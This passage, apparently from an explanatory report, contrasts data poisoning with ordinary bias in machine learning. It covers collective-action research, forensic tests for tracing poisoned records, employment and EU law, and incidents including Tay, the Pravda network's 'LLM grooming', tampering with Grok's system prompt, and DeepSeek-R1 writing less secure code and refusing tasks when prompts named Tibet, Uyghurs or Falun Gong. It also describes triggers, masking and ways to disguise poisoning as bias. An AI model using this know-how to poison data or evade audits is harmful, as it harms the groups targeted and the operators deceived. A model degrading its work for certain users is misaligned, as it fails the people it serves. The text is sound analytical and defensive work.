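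In one test, two groups interfered with each other even though they used different characters and wanted different labels. Neither character appeared in the ordinary résumés, and the software that splits text into tokens treated the two as identical, so the model received one signal with two contradictory labels. One group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With two other characters that occasionally appeared in ordinary résumés, the groups did not harm each other, and at low participation they helped each other. Organisers who can't inspect the model would find it hard to predict which outcome to expect.

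Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out the general pattern. Take $M$ groups of equal size that together make up a share $\bar\alpha$ of the data. Let $p$ be the share of each group's records that carry a particular version of the signal, and let $\kappa$ stand for the resistance from everyone else's data, with allowances for sampling error and an imperfect classifier. A group's success at that version is then guaranteed under these conditions:

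| Relation between the groups | Condition |
|---|---|
| Same signal, same label | $\bar\alpha p > \kappa$ |
| Signals that do not overlap | $\bar\alpha p / M > \kappa$ |
| Same signal, different labels | no guarantee at any size, if $\kappa$ is zero or more |

If $p$ is above one half, four groups with 1% of the data each can thus overcome a resistance of 2% by cooperating, but none of them can do it alone. In simulations where four groups together held 40% of the data, the average guarantee was 0.97 when groups of similar size wanted the same label and close to zero when they wanted different ones.

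The researchers also trained classifiers on artificial and US census data that two groups had edited. Boosted trees met or exceeded the guarantee in all 60 set-ups and logistic regression did so in 58, but in 17 of the 60 the guarantee was too weak to be informative. The tests measured whether signals worked, not whether a model became fairer. However, the theory also covers erasure, and implies that people who benefit from a bias could organise to protect it and cancel a minority's efforts.

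### The dispute over justified poisoning

All these methods count as data poisoning, because the definition does not depend on motive. People disagree about whether they are attacks. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because users are legitimately pursuing their own interests where these differ from the firm's. Karan and colleagues object to the usual terms "attackers" and "defenders", because the terms imply that the system is good for everyone and worth defending. They do not claim that all collective action is beneficial.

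One argument for such action is that companies train models on people's data without getting their consent to how the model will treat them, so those people are entitled to decide what data to hand over. This argument is most persuasive when participants change only their own records. It does not obviously justify submitting ratings from invented users, or imposing the resulting model on members of a minority who never joined the collective.

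The other argument is about redress. Ben-Dov and colleagues point out that a company has little reason to adopt a fairness method that increases its model's error rate. People whom the model treats unfairly may then have no remedy other than altering the data.

Opponents of such campaigns can argue that they harm the operator and third parties. Ben-Dov and colleagues suggest that borrowers without a credit history could report their paid rent and bills as repaid loans. These borrowers may well be reliable, but the lender would still be training its model on false records. In another of their examples, patients whose data train an insurer's treatment model consistently report "still in pain" instead of "fine". This makes the data more accurate if the patients had been understating their pain, but if they are exaggerating, the model may recommend the wrong treatment to people who had no part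 in the campaign.

The harm to others is not always large. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examined listeners who coordinated their playlists to promote an artist. The participants' own recommendations stayed as relevant as before, and in an optimistic scenario the campaign improved the service by helping it find emerging artists. Still, a recommendation list has a fixed length, so each song the campaign adds displaces another.

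People who argue from redress ask whether the original model was wrong about the group and whether the operator refused to correct it, while people who argue from harm ask who bears the new errors. In the loan example from the first section, suppose B's members get the model to approve 45 of their 50 good applicants instead of 40, and nothing else changes. Five more creditworthy people get loans, and the lender gains five good customers. If B's bad applicants instead get 15 loans that they will not repay, there was no wrong to redress and the lender bears the losses.

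The two sides may be unable to tell which case applies, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. A lender could find out by lending to a random sample of the people it normally refuses, but that would not answer the objection that the borrowers supplied false records. Ben-Dov and colleagues warn that people could use collective action to enrich themselves or harm other communities, and suggest that it may need regulation.

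## Telling poisoning from ordinary bias

Poisoning and ordinary bias can produce the same gap between two groups. They differ in whether someone altered the data or the model to shift the model's outcomes.

Bias counts as poisoning only if someone altered the data in order to change a model. A technician who deletes old records to save disk space, and happens to delete most of the women's records, has altered the data but did not intend to change a model. A loan officer who spent years refusing Black applicants meant to harm them, but wasn't trying to influence a model that the lender would train on those decisions a decade later. Both cases are ordinary bias, although the second is also deliberate discrimination.

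### Where ordinary bias comes from

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Barocas and Selbst (2015) showed how each step of building a hiring model can unintentionally disadvantage a group. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on its decisions may learn to do the same. If it has hired few older people, the training data contain few examples of what makes them successful, and the model learns mainly from the younger majority. A model that relies on a coarse feature, such as the reputation of an applicant's university, will overlook skilled people from groups that attend prestigious universities less often.

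Some features predict job performance but also reveal group membership. Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. It left distance out because people of different races often live in different neighbourhoods. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious point at which a feature's correlation with group membership becomes strong enough to rule the feature out.

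The bias in Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool came from both past decisions and a shortage of data on women. The Reuters journalist Jeffrey Dastin described the tool in *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool That Showed Bias Against Women* (2018). In 2014, a team at Amazon began work on programs that gave job applicants one to five stars, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon had found that the tool did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Engineers removed the effect of those terms but could not rule out that the programs would discriminate based on others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate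 candidates.

Labels can be biased even when every entry is accurate. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The score predicted a patient's medical costs, as a proxy for need, and did not use race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for being automatically put forward for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. In a simulation that removed this difference, the Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

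The health score is also the clearer case of the two, because the researchers could test their explanation. When they and the manufacturer replaced cost with a measure that combined cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%, which leaves little of the gap for poisoning to explain. No such test has been published for Amazon's tool, but ten years of mostly male résumés are enough to explain its bias, and nobody has reported any tampering.

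### When the owner does it on purpose

An employer who wants to exclude a group could look for an innocent-looking feature that reveals who belongs to it, such as distance from work, and base hiring decisions on that feature. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, call this masking. The employer could also skew the data, as the developer of the crime-prediction tool does in Solans and colleagues' example.

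An owner who edits training data to disguise intentional discrimination, a practice called masking, meets the literal definition of data poisoning. Masking still deserves its own category because the owner is not a victim. Access controls can't stop someone who is entitled to grant access, and an investigator who asks the owner for the edit history is relying on the suspect to provide it. The records may not show whether the owner was attacked or is masking, because they look the same whether an employee relabeled them against the owner's wishes or on a manager's orders.

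In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst considered masking technically feasible but less pressing than unintentional discrimination. They argued that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from a complex and costly disguise. The argument about cost is weaker now, since label flipping requires only access to a label file. They also argued that unintentional bias is likely to be far more common and easier to overlook, and this point does not depend on the cost of masking.

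An owner may also discover an ordinary bias and keep it because it is convenient. Since the owner hasn't altered anything, this is neither poisoning nor masking in the sense above, though it may be just as bad for the people affected.

### The same labels from two histories

Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model on X-rays that include 1,000 women with the disease. In one case, the hospital pays its annotators by the image and gives them a guide that shows only men's chests, and they label 250 of these women as healthy. In the other, the annotators label every image correctly, but an insider changes the same 250 labels to healthy before training. The label files are identical, so training with the same settings and random numbers produces the same model, and any audit of that model gives the same result in both cases.

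Let $a$ stand for the attack, $c$ for carelessness, $D$ for the training data and $\theta$ for the trained model. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack are

$$\frac{P(a \mid D, \theta)}{P(c \mid D, \theta)} = \frac{P(D \mid a)}{P(D \mid c)} \cdot \frac{P(a)}{P(c)}.$$

The history affects the model only through the data, so the model does not appear on the right-hand side. Someone who already has the data therefore learns nothing more about the cause by testing the model, though someone who has only the model can still learn a little, to the extent that its behaviour reveals what was in the data.

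In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model directly, not through the data. If the owner retrains the model several times on the same data and the gap between groups disappears, the data were probably not the cause.

Chang and colleagues treat under-representation as a special case of adversarial sampling, in which an attacker chooses which genuine records go into the training set. They also treat mislabelling in one part of the population as a special case of adversarial labelling. An attacker who can choose records freely can produce the same dataset as a careless collector, and many others. Chang and colleagues warn that their attacks would be easy to carry out unnoticed because the results resemble historical discrimination or selection bias.

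Solans and colleagues suggest using their attack to estimate the most harm that accidental labelling errors could do, for example if human annotators systematically mislabelled pictures of people with a certain skin colour.

### Patterns in the data

Ordinary labelling mistakes and deliberate poisoning could produce the same data, but one may be more likely to have done so. Annotators mostly make mistakes on doubtful images, while an insider who flips labels at random also mislabels obvious cases. After such an attack, a radiologist who reread the 250 images would notice many women with unmistakable pneumonia.

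An attacker can disguise poisoning as ordinary bias by flipping the labels of only doubtful cases, but this weakens the attack. If the aim is to make a model miss disease in women's X-rays, for example, the model will still detect disease in the women whose X-rays show it clearly.

Wrong labels on clear cases can also arise without an attack. Kulkarni and colleagues list automatic labelling tools, clinical bias and disagreement between physicians as common sources of error in medical data, and argue that these make poisoned labels hard to detect. For example, a tool that extracts diagnoses from written reports might misread a phrase that one women's clinic always uses, and so mislabel even the clinic's clearest cases.

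Lopsided errors in the training data are weaker evidence of poisoning than they seem, even if careless people tend to err both ways and attackers only one way. Errors that favor and harm a group equally barely change the model's decisions, so nobody would have investigated. Once there is a gap between groups to explain, the errors behind it are probably lopsided whatever their cause.

### Who supplied the records, and when

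The edit history is usually better evidence than the labels. If one account changed 250 labels, all for female patients, in one night after the annotators had finished, careless annotation does not explain the changes. An innocent cause is still possible, such as a script that matched labels to the wrong patients, but that would probably have scrambled the male patients' labels too. This assumes that the attacker could not edit the history.

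An investigator can also check whether the errors come from a few contributors. Suppose 20 annotators each labelled 50 of the 1,000 women. If they were all equally careless, each would make 12 or 13 of the 250 errors on average, and it would be unusual for anyone to make more than 22. If five annotators made all the errors, equal carelessness would not explain the pattern. Those five could be malicious, or they could have received a faulty guide. An even spread does not rule out poisoning, because someone with access to the database can change labels under everybody's name. Changes made by the collectives in the previous section are also spread out, because each member alters only their own record.

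Checking records one by one cannot reveal poisoning when every record is genuine, as in one version of Chang and colleagues' attack. But the selection of those records had a measurable effect. An unconstrained model trained on the poisoned COMPAS data had an equalized-odds gap of 0.54 on that data, compared with 0.30 when the researchers drew the additional records at random from the same pool. An investigator with access to the source, here court records, can draw a random sample and make the same comparison. This would show that the selection was not random, but it would not prove poisoning, because a clerk who copied all the files from one courthouse would also have made a non-random selection.

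### Collecting the data again

Fresh data can help separate the causes further if the investigator collects them carefully. If the hospital has experts relabel a random sample of images, and they disagree with the old labels mainly for women, this measures the error but does not identify its cause. If the hospital instead repeats the original labeling process, with the same kind of annotators, pay and instructions, carelessness should produce much the same errors again, while errors from a one-off edit to the old file should not recur.

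The same reasoning applies to records that accumulate by themselves. Chang and colleagues cite work by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou on lenders, who see repayment only from the people they approved. A lender who waits another year and retrains still has no repayment data on the people it rejected. A gap that persists through several rounds of collection is therefore evidence for ordinary bias, but weak evidence if an attacker might still have access. A gap might also disappear because the applicants really changed.

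### Triggers

A trigger is the strongest evidence of poisoning that a model's behaviour alone can provide. If a loan model refuses applicants from one group only when the requested amount ends in 37 cents, ordinary bias in the training data is an unlikely explanation.

However, Amazon's tool also reacted to a particular word, "women's", which was not a planted trigger. The word is real evidence of the applicant's sex, and it appeared in résumés throughout the historical data. A signal is much more suspicious if it is arbitrary, rare in ordinary data and unconnected with the group. Dialect is harder to judge. Abbas and colleagues deliberately taught models to respond more offensively to African American Vernacular English, but a model could plausibly learn a milder version of this bias from ordinary web text. Failing to find a trigger proves little, for the reasons given in the section on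 backdoors.

### Tracing an error back to training records

If the hospital knows of a woman whose pneumonia the model missed, it can try to find the training records responsible. One method uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's penalty on a test case $z'$ would change if the training set of $n$ records had not contained the record $z$:

$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

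Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training penalty, which the attackers in the third section also used to place their poison. A large negative value means that removing the record would lower the patient's penalty. Replacing the patient's penalty with a smooth measure of unfairness gives each record's contribution to the gap between groups.

Influence functions work for linear models but do poorly on neural networks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used them to trace a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 image classifier, and both precision (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that were flagged) were below 69%. On the larger ImageNet collection, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Part of the problem is that poisoned records work as a group, so removing one of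 250 wrong labels changes almost nothing because the other 249 remain.

Shan and colleagues therefore trace groups of records:

1. Measure how each training record affects the model's parameters, and cluster the records with similar effects.
2. Make the model "unlearn" one cluster, which approximates training without it. If the error is still there, discard that cluster as innocent.
3. Cluster the remaining records again and repeat until no more can be discarded.

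They tested this on six kinds of poisoning attack against image classifiers and malware detectors, with precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%. Another test, especially relevant to group-conditional backdoors, used triggers that work only on images from a particular source class. Precision and recall fell by less than four percentage points. When the researchers disguised poison by moving it closer to clean data, the attack usually failed before the tracing did.

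The first round of the procedure also tests whether poisoning caused the error. A poisoned model should keep making the error after it unlearns the innocent cluster. An ordinary error depends on the whole training set, so unlearning either cluster should change it. Shan and colleagues tried this test on evasion attacks and on 100 ordinary errors per task, and found no false positives.

This result is impressive, but it shows only that the method can tell poisoning from errors with scattered causes. If careless annotators produced the hospital's 250 wrong labels, those labels would affect the model in the same way as an insider's, and the method should flag them just as readily. The researchers tested it on a random selection of ordinary errors, not on errors they had traced to biased labelling. The method also starts from a single misclassified input, but a clean model would have missed some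 of the same patients that a biased model misses.

In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace an error to the participants who caused it, rather than to individual records. In a 2024 version of the paper, they say that Shan and colleagues' method performs less well when the training data are unbalanced. That could be a serious weakness here, since data about minorities are often unbalanced.

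Finding the poisoned records does not show who planted them. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an error so that investigators blame an innocent supplier. They recommend assigning blame only when there are reliable records of where the data came from and a person has checked the result. Even at 98.4% precision, 1,000 flagged records could include 16 that were not poisoned.

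### Weighing the evidence

Suspicious evidence can still leave poisoning unlikely if poisoning is rare to begin with. Suppose that of all the hospitals that discover such a gap, one in 200 has suffered an attack. (Nobody knows the real figure.) The hospital finds that one account entered most of the wrong labels. Suppose this happens in 60% of poisoning cases and 3% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.60/0.03, or 20, and the odds of poisoning become

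$$\frac{1}{199} \times 20 \approx 0.10,$$

which is a probability of about 9%.

The hospital then finds that the account made all its changes in one night, after the labelling had finished. Suppose this happens in 80% of poisoning cases and 8% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 10. Combining the two ratios gives a 50% probability of poisoning, but only if the two findings are independent. They probably aren't, since a single faulty upload would explain both. If 40% of the ordinary cases with one dominant account also involve late changes, the second ratio is only 2.

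| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| A gap between groups | 1 | 0.5% |
| One account entered most of the errors | 20 | 9% |
| Late changes as well, if independent | 200 | 50% |
| Late changes as well, if one upload often explains both | 40 | 17% |

*Invented figures for a hospital that discovers a gap.*

The hospital would need a combined ratio of about 3,800 to reach 95%. Few patterns in the data could provide that, but a working trigger might, or a message in which the account's owner describes the plan. The same tests apply to incidents outside the laboratory, where there is usually less evidence.

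At 17%, the hospital has no basis for accusing anyone, but it has good reason to suspend the account and preserve the logs. It should correct the labels whatever the cause, because the patients need a better model.

### Where the law depends on the cause

American employment law treats intended and unintended discrimination differently. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a disparate-treatment claim requires proof that an employer intentionally treated people differently because of race or sex, while a disparate-impact claim requires no proof of intent. As Barocas and Selbst explain, the plaintiff in a disparate-impact case first shows that a practice disproportionately affects a group. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff may then point to a less discriminatory alternative. Plaintiffs can win compensatory and punitive damages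 only for intentional discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order did not repeal the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

An employer who masks deliberate discrimination as ordinary model bias is exposed to a disparate-treatment claim, though intent may be hard to prove. If an outsider poisoned the model, the employer had no discriminatory intent, so an applicant would normally have to rely on disparate impact, as with ordinary bias. Title VII would not usually apply to the attacker, who is not the employer. An employer who knowingly keeps a convenient bias falls between these two cases. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

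Poisoning could make a disparate-impact claim easier or harder to win. Barocas and Selbst argue that the doctrine works better against faulty models than against accurate models that rely on proxies, and a poisoned model is faulty. But they also note that a predictive test need not be perfect. A model poisoned against a small group may still predict job performance well overall, which would help the employer's defence.

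The European Union's AI Act has separate rules on biased data and on poisoning. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include software that sorts CVs and some credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias and take measures to correct it (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). Their data practices must also cover where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them, which an investigation into poisoning would need to know. Article 4a lets providers process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

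The duties in Article 10 apply whatever the cause of the bias, so a provider who finds a gap cannot wait to address it until someone establishes whether it was planted. The cause does matter under Article 15, which requires appropriate protection against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's outputs or performance, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and model poisoning. This wording clearly applies to outsiders, but less clearly to an annotator who abuses their authority to edit labels, and hardly at all to an owner who biases their own system.

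*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning research on robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's outputs whether or not an adversary caused them. By contrast, Article 15 of the Act puts resilience to errors and faults under robustness, and protection against attackers under cybersecurity. It also addresses ordinary bias by requiring providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later training.

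Neither duty applies yet. After a 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the planned European standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for how thoroughly to look for bias or poisoning.

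The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also handles the two in separate documents. Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The institute's guidance on bias, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), sorts bias by source into systemic, human, and statistical or computational bias. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) adds that all three can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. These definitions can overlap. A model that an attacker has biased against women through its training data is poisoned under the catalogue's definition and has a statistical bias under the 2022 guidance, so a company with separate security and fairness teams needs both to investigate it.

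## Incidents outside the laboratory

The tests in the previous section require edit histories, training data or a clean model for comparison, which usually only the owner of a deployed system has. When the system misbehaves, everyone else has to rely on the owner's statements and on tests of the finished product. These are often enough to answer at least some of three questions: whether someone tampered with the system, whether the tampering reached the training data or the model rather than only the prompts and search results the model worked from, and whether a group of people fared worse or better. None of the incidents below has a clear yes for all three.

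| Incident | Tampering | What it reached | Effect on a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot (2016) | Yes, by users | Its inputs, and possibly its training data | Racist tweets and Holocaust denial |
| Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites (2025–26) | Yes, by mass publication of false stories | Search results; no proof of an effect through training | Russian speakers see more state sources, but mostly not from this network |
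| Grok, xAI's chatbot (May 2025) | Yes, according to xAI | The system prompt | Talk of "white genocide" in South Africa |
| DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model (2025) | No evidence of any | The bias is in the model itself | Less secure code when prompts name certain groups |
| Poison Fountain and r/poison (2026) | Yes, openly | Search results in one case | No group targeted |

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young Americans and was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours. By then, according to *Tay*, a BBC news report from that week, it had become a "holocaust-denying racist". Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

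Users had found they could ask Tay to repeat whatever they wrote. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that this accounted for some of the offensive tweets, but that Tay composed others itself. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* similarly reports that Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive remarks of its own.

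Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which people often cite as an example of data poisoning, fits that description only if it was updating its parameters or its stock of replies from its conversations. If it was only drawing on what people had just said to it, users manipulated its inputs rather than its training data. The description could apply only to the tweets Tay composed itself, because repeating a sentence on request does not change a model. Microsoft did not disclose the flaw at the time, so the reports from that week do not show whether users poisoned Tay's training data.

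Microsoft's chatbot Tay insulted people in public, which is itself a harm, but no one has published a comparison of how it answered users from different groups, so its effect on particular groups is unclear.

### The Pravda network

Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims, published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, wrote in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that its purpose was to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". As evidence that propagandists had this aim, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark does not prove what the network's operators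 intend, though publishing 10,000 articles a day seems to make little sense if they are only for human readers.

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from a Russian fake news network. According to UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, it asked about each story with an innocent, a leading and a malign prompt, which produced 450 answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and reached no conclusion in 18.2%.

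The famous figure of one third depends on the mix of questions. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, on a different set of false claims. In French, it repeated them in one of ten answers to innocent questions, seven of ten answers to leading questions and nine of ten answers to malign ones. The average of 57% is much higher than the rate that someone asking in good faith would have seen.

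High repetition rates aren't specific to Pravda's claims either. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The comparison with the Pravda results is rough because the chatbots were newer and not all the claims came from the network. Still, it suggests that chatbots are generally prone to repeating false claims, a weakness that Pravda may exploit without having caused it.

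### Grooming or gaps in the search results

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also accused it of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. This last objection seems inconsistent with the published breakdown, which has a separate category for debunked claims.

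In their own test, the researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots in Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were responses to narrow prompts that closely matched stories on those sites, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations.

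Alyukov and colleagues attributed the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for one of these topics finds only unreliable pages and bases its answer on them. They argue that if grooming had succeeded, Pravda citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

This is good evidence that the network had not corrupted chatbots generally, but deliberate manipulation can itself create a data void. Someone who invents an event creates a void, because mainstream outlets have nothing to report, and fills it with the false story. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives an example. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that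 there was no evidence. Mainstream outlets had not covered the capture because, according to GDI, it had not happened. Alyukov and colleagues themselves allow that some voids may be artificial.

### The latest tests

Several other groups have since measured the influence of Russian sources. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, published a test in five languages in October 2025. The British think tank Demos examined claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a body under EU sanctions that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarises the results. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, covers the Latvian parliamentary election. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), published in the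 *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, describes the largest test.

| Test | Questions about | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, 13 prompts | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| ISD | 300 queries, neutral to malicious | not given | 18% contained content attributed to the Russian state |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims of one sanctioned foundation | 3,000 | About one in six supported or amplified the claim |
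| GDI | Topics without mainstream coverage | 128 from each of two models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | 18,263 | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin themes and general news on Ukraine | nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives |

These figures measure different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model went on to question it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large did so in 48%. As a share of all answers on contested claims, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. These rates are still high, but the questions were chosen because reliable coverage was missing.

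Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because a larger sample reduces noise but does not make questions about data voids resemble ordinary questions. Their more informative finding is that the rate was below 10% even for questions drawn from the propaganda itself, and lower still for general questions about Ukraine. Most people who ask a chatbot about the war will therefore not get the Kremlin's version, though people who ask about an obscure invented incident may.

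The Latvian study is the most relevant to unequal treatment because it compared languages. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. A comparison during the Swedish election found a rate of 20.9% for Russian-language answers. Latvia's Russian-speaking voters were therefore far more likely than Latvian speakers to be shown sources linked to hostile states, and the answers rarely disclosed those links. The answers were generally factual, however, so the difference was in exposure to these sources rather than in accuracy.

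The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those hostile-state citations. Openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of them, and the share did not rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages, not to coordinated interference. They also found that hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain why Russian speakers see so much state media. Voids may still explain why a chatbot cites an obscure Pravda page.

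### Whether Pravda has reached the training data

None of these results shows that the network has changed a model's parameters. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves refer to chatbots' "retrieved data", and a citation of a Pravda page is evidence that the chatbot retrieved it. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would better test what a model learned in training. Even then, a model that repeated a Kremlin claim might have learned it from a news report or a government website.

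Pravda articles may well be in some training sets. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model for European languages whose developers removed the network's sites from their data. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way before. The network's 3.6 million articles a year probably contain more text than the poison in any of the laboratory experiments on planted preferences. But many developers remove duplicates, which reduces the effect of repeating a story, and only they could find out how many articles remain.

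The same paper describes a form of bias that requires no attack on AI. Most Russian-language web pages are published under Russian law, and according to the paper, unfiltered data from these pages could teach a model anti-LGBT hate speech. A government that restricts what its citizens may publish can bias a model against gay people without considering training data.

### Grok and "white genocide"

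For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to a false claim about violence against white South Africans. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), one such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

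Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives with each user's message. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) that the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised new checks on employees' changes to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

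If the company's account is right, this was insider tampering with the prompt, not data or model poisoning. The model's parameters stayed the same, so xAI could undo the damage by restoring the prompt, whereas it would have had to retrain or otherwise repair a poisoned model. The account comes from the company alone, although it fits the sudden start and end of the behaviour. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for biased political answers in February and has since published Grok's system prompts.

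Two months later, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI then removed a directive from the system prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that toxic output was not surprising from a model first trained on unfiltered online data. On that view, the prompt only brought out what the model had already learned, and no one needed to tamper with the training data.

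Both episodes concerned what Grok said about groups. The May change made Grok spread a story that casts white South Africans as victims and, by implication, Black South Africans as perpetrators. There is no published evidence that Grok gave users of one race worse help than users of another.

### DeepSeek-R1 and code for Tibet

The clearest measured difference between groups comes from a case with no known attacker. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, on 50 programming tasks. The researchers added a line to the system prompt, irrelevant to the task, about who the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests.

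CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no political trigger, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

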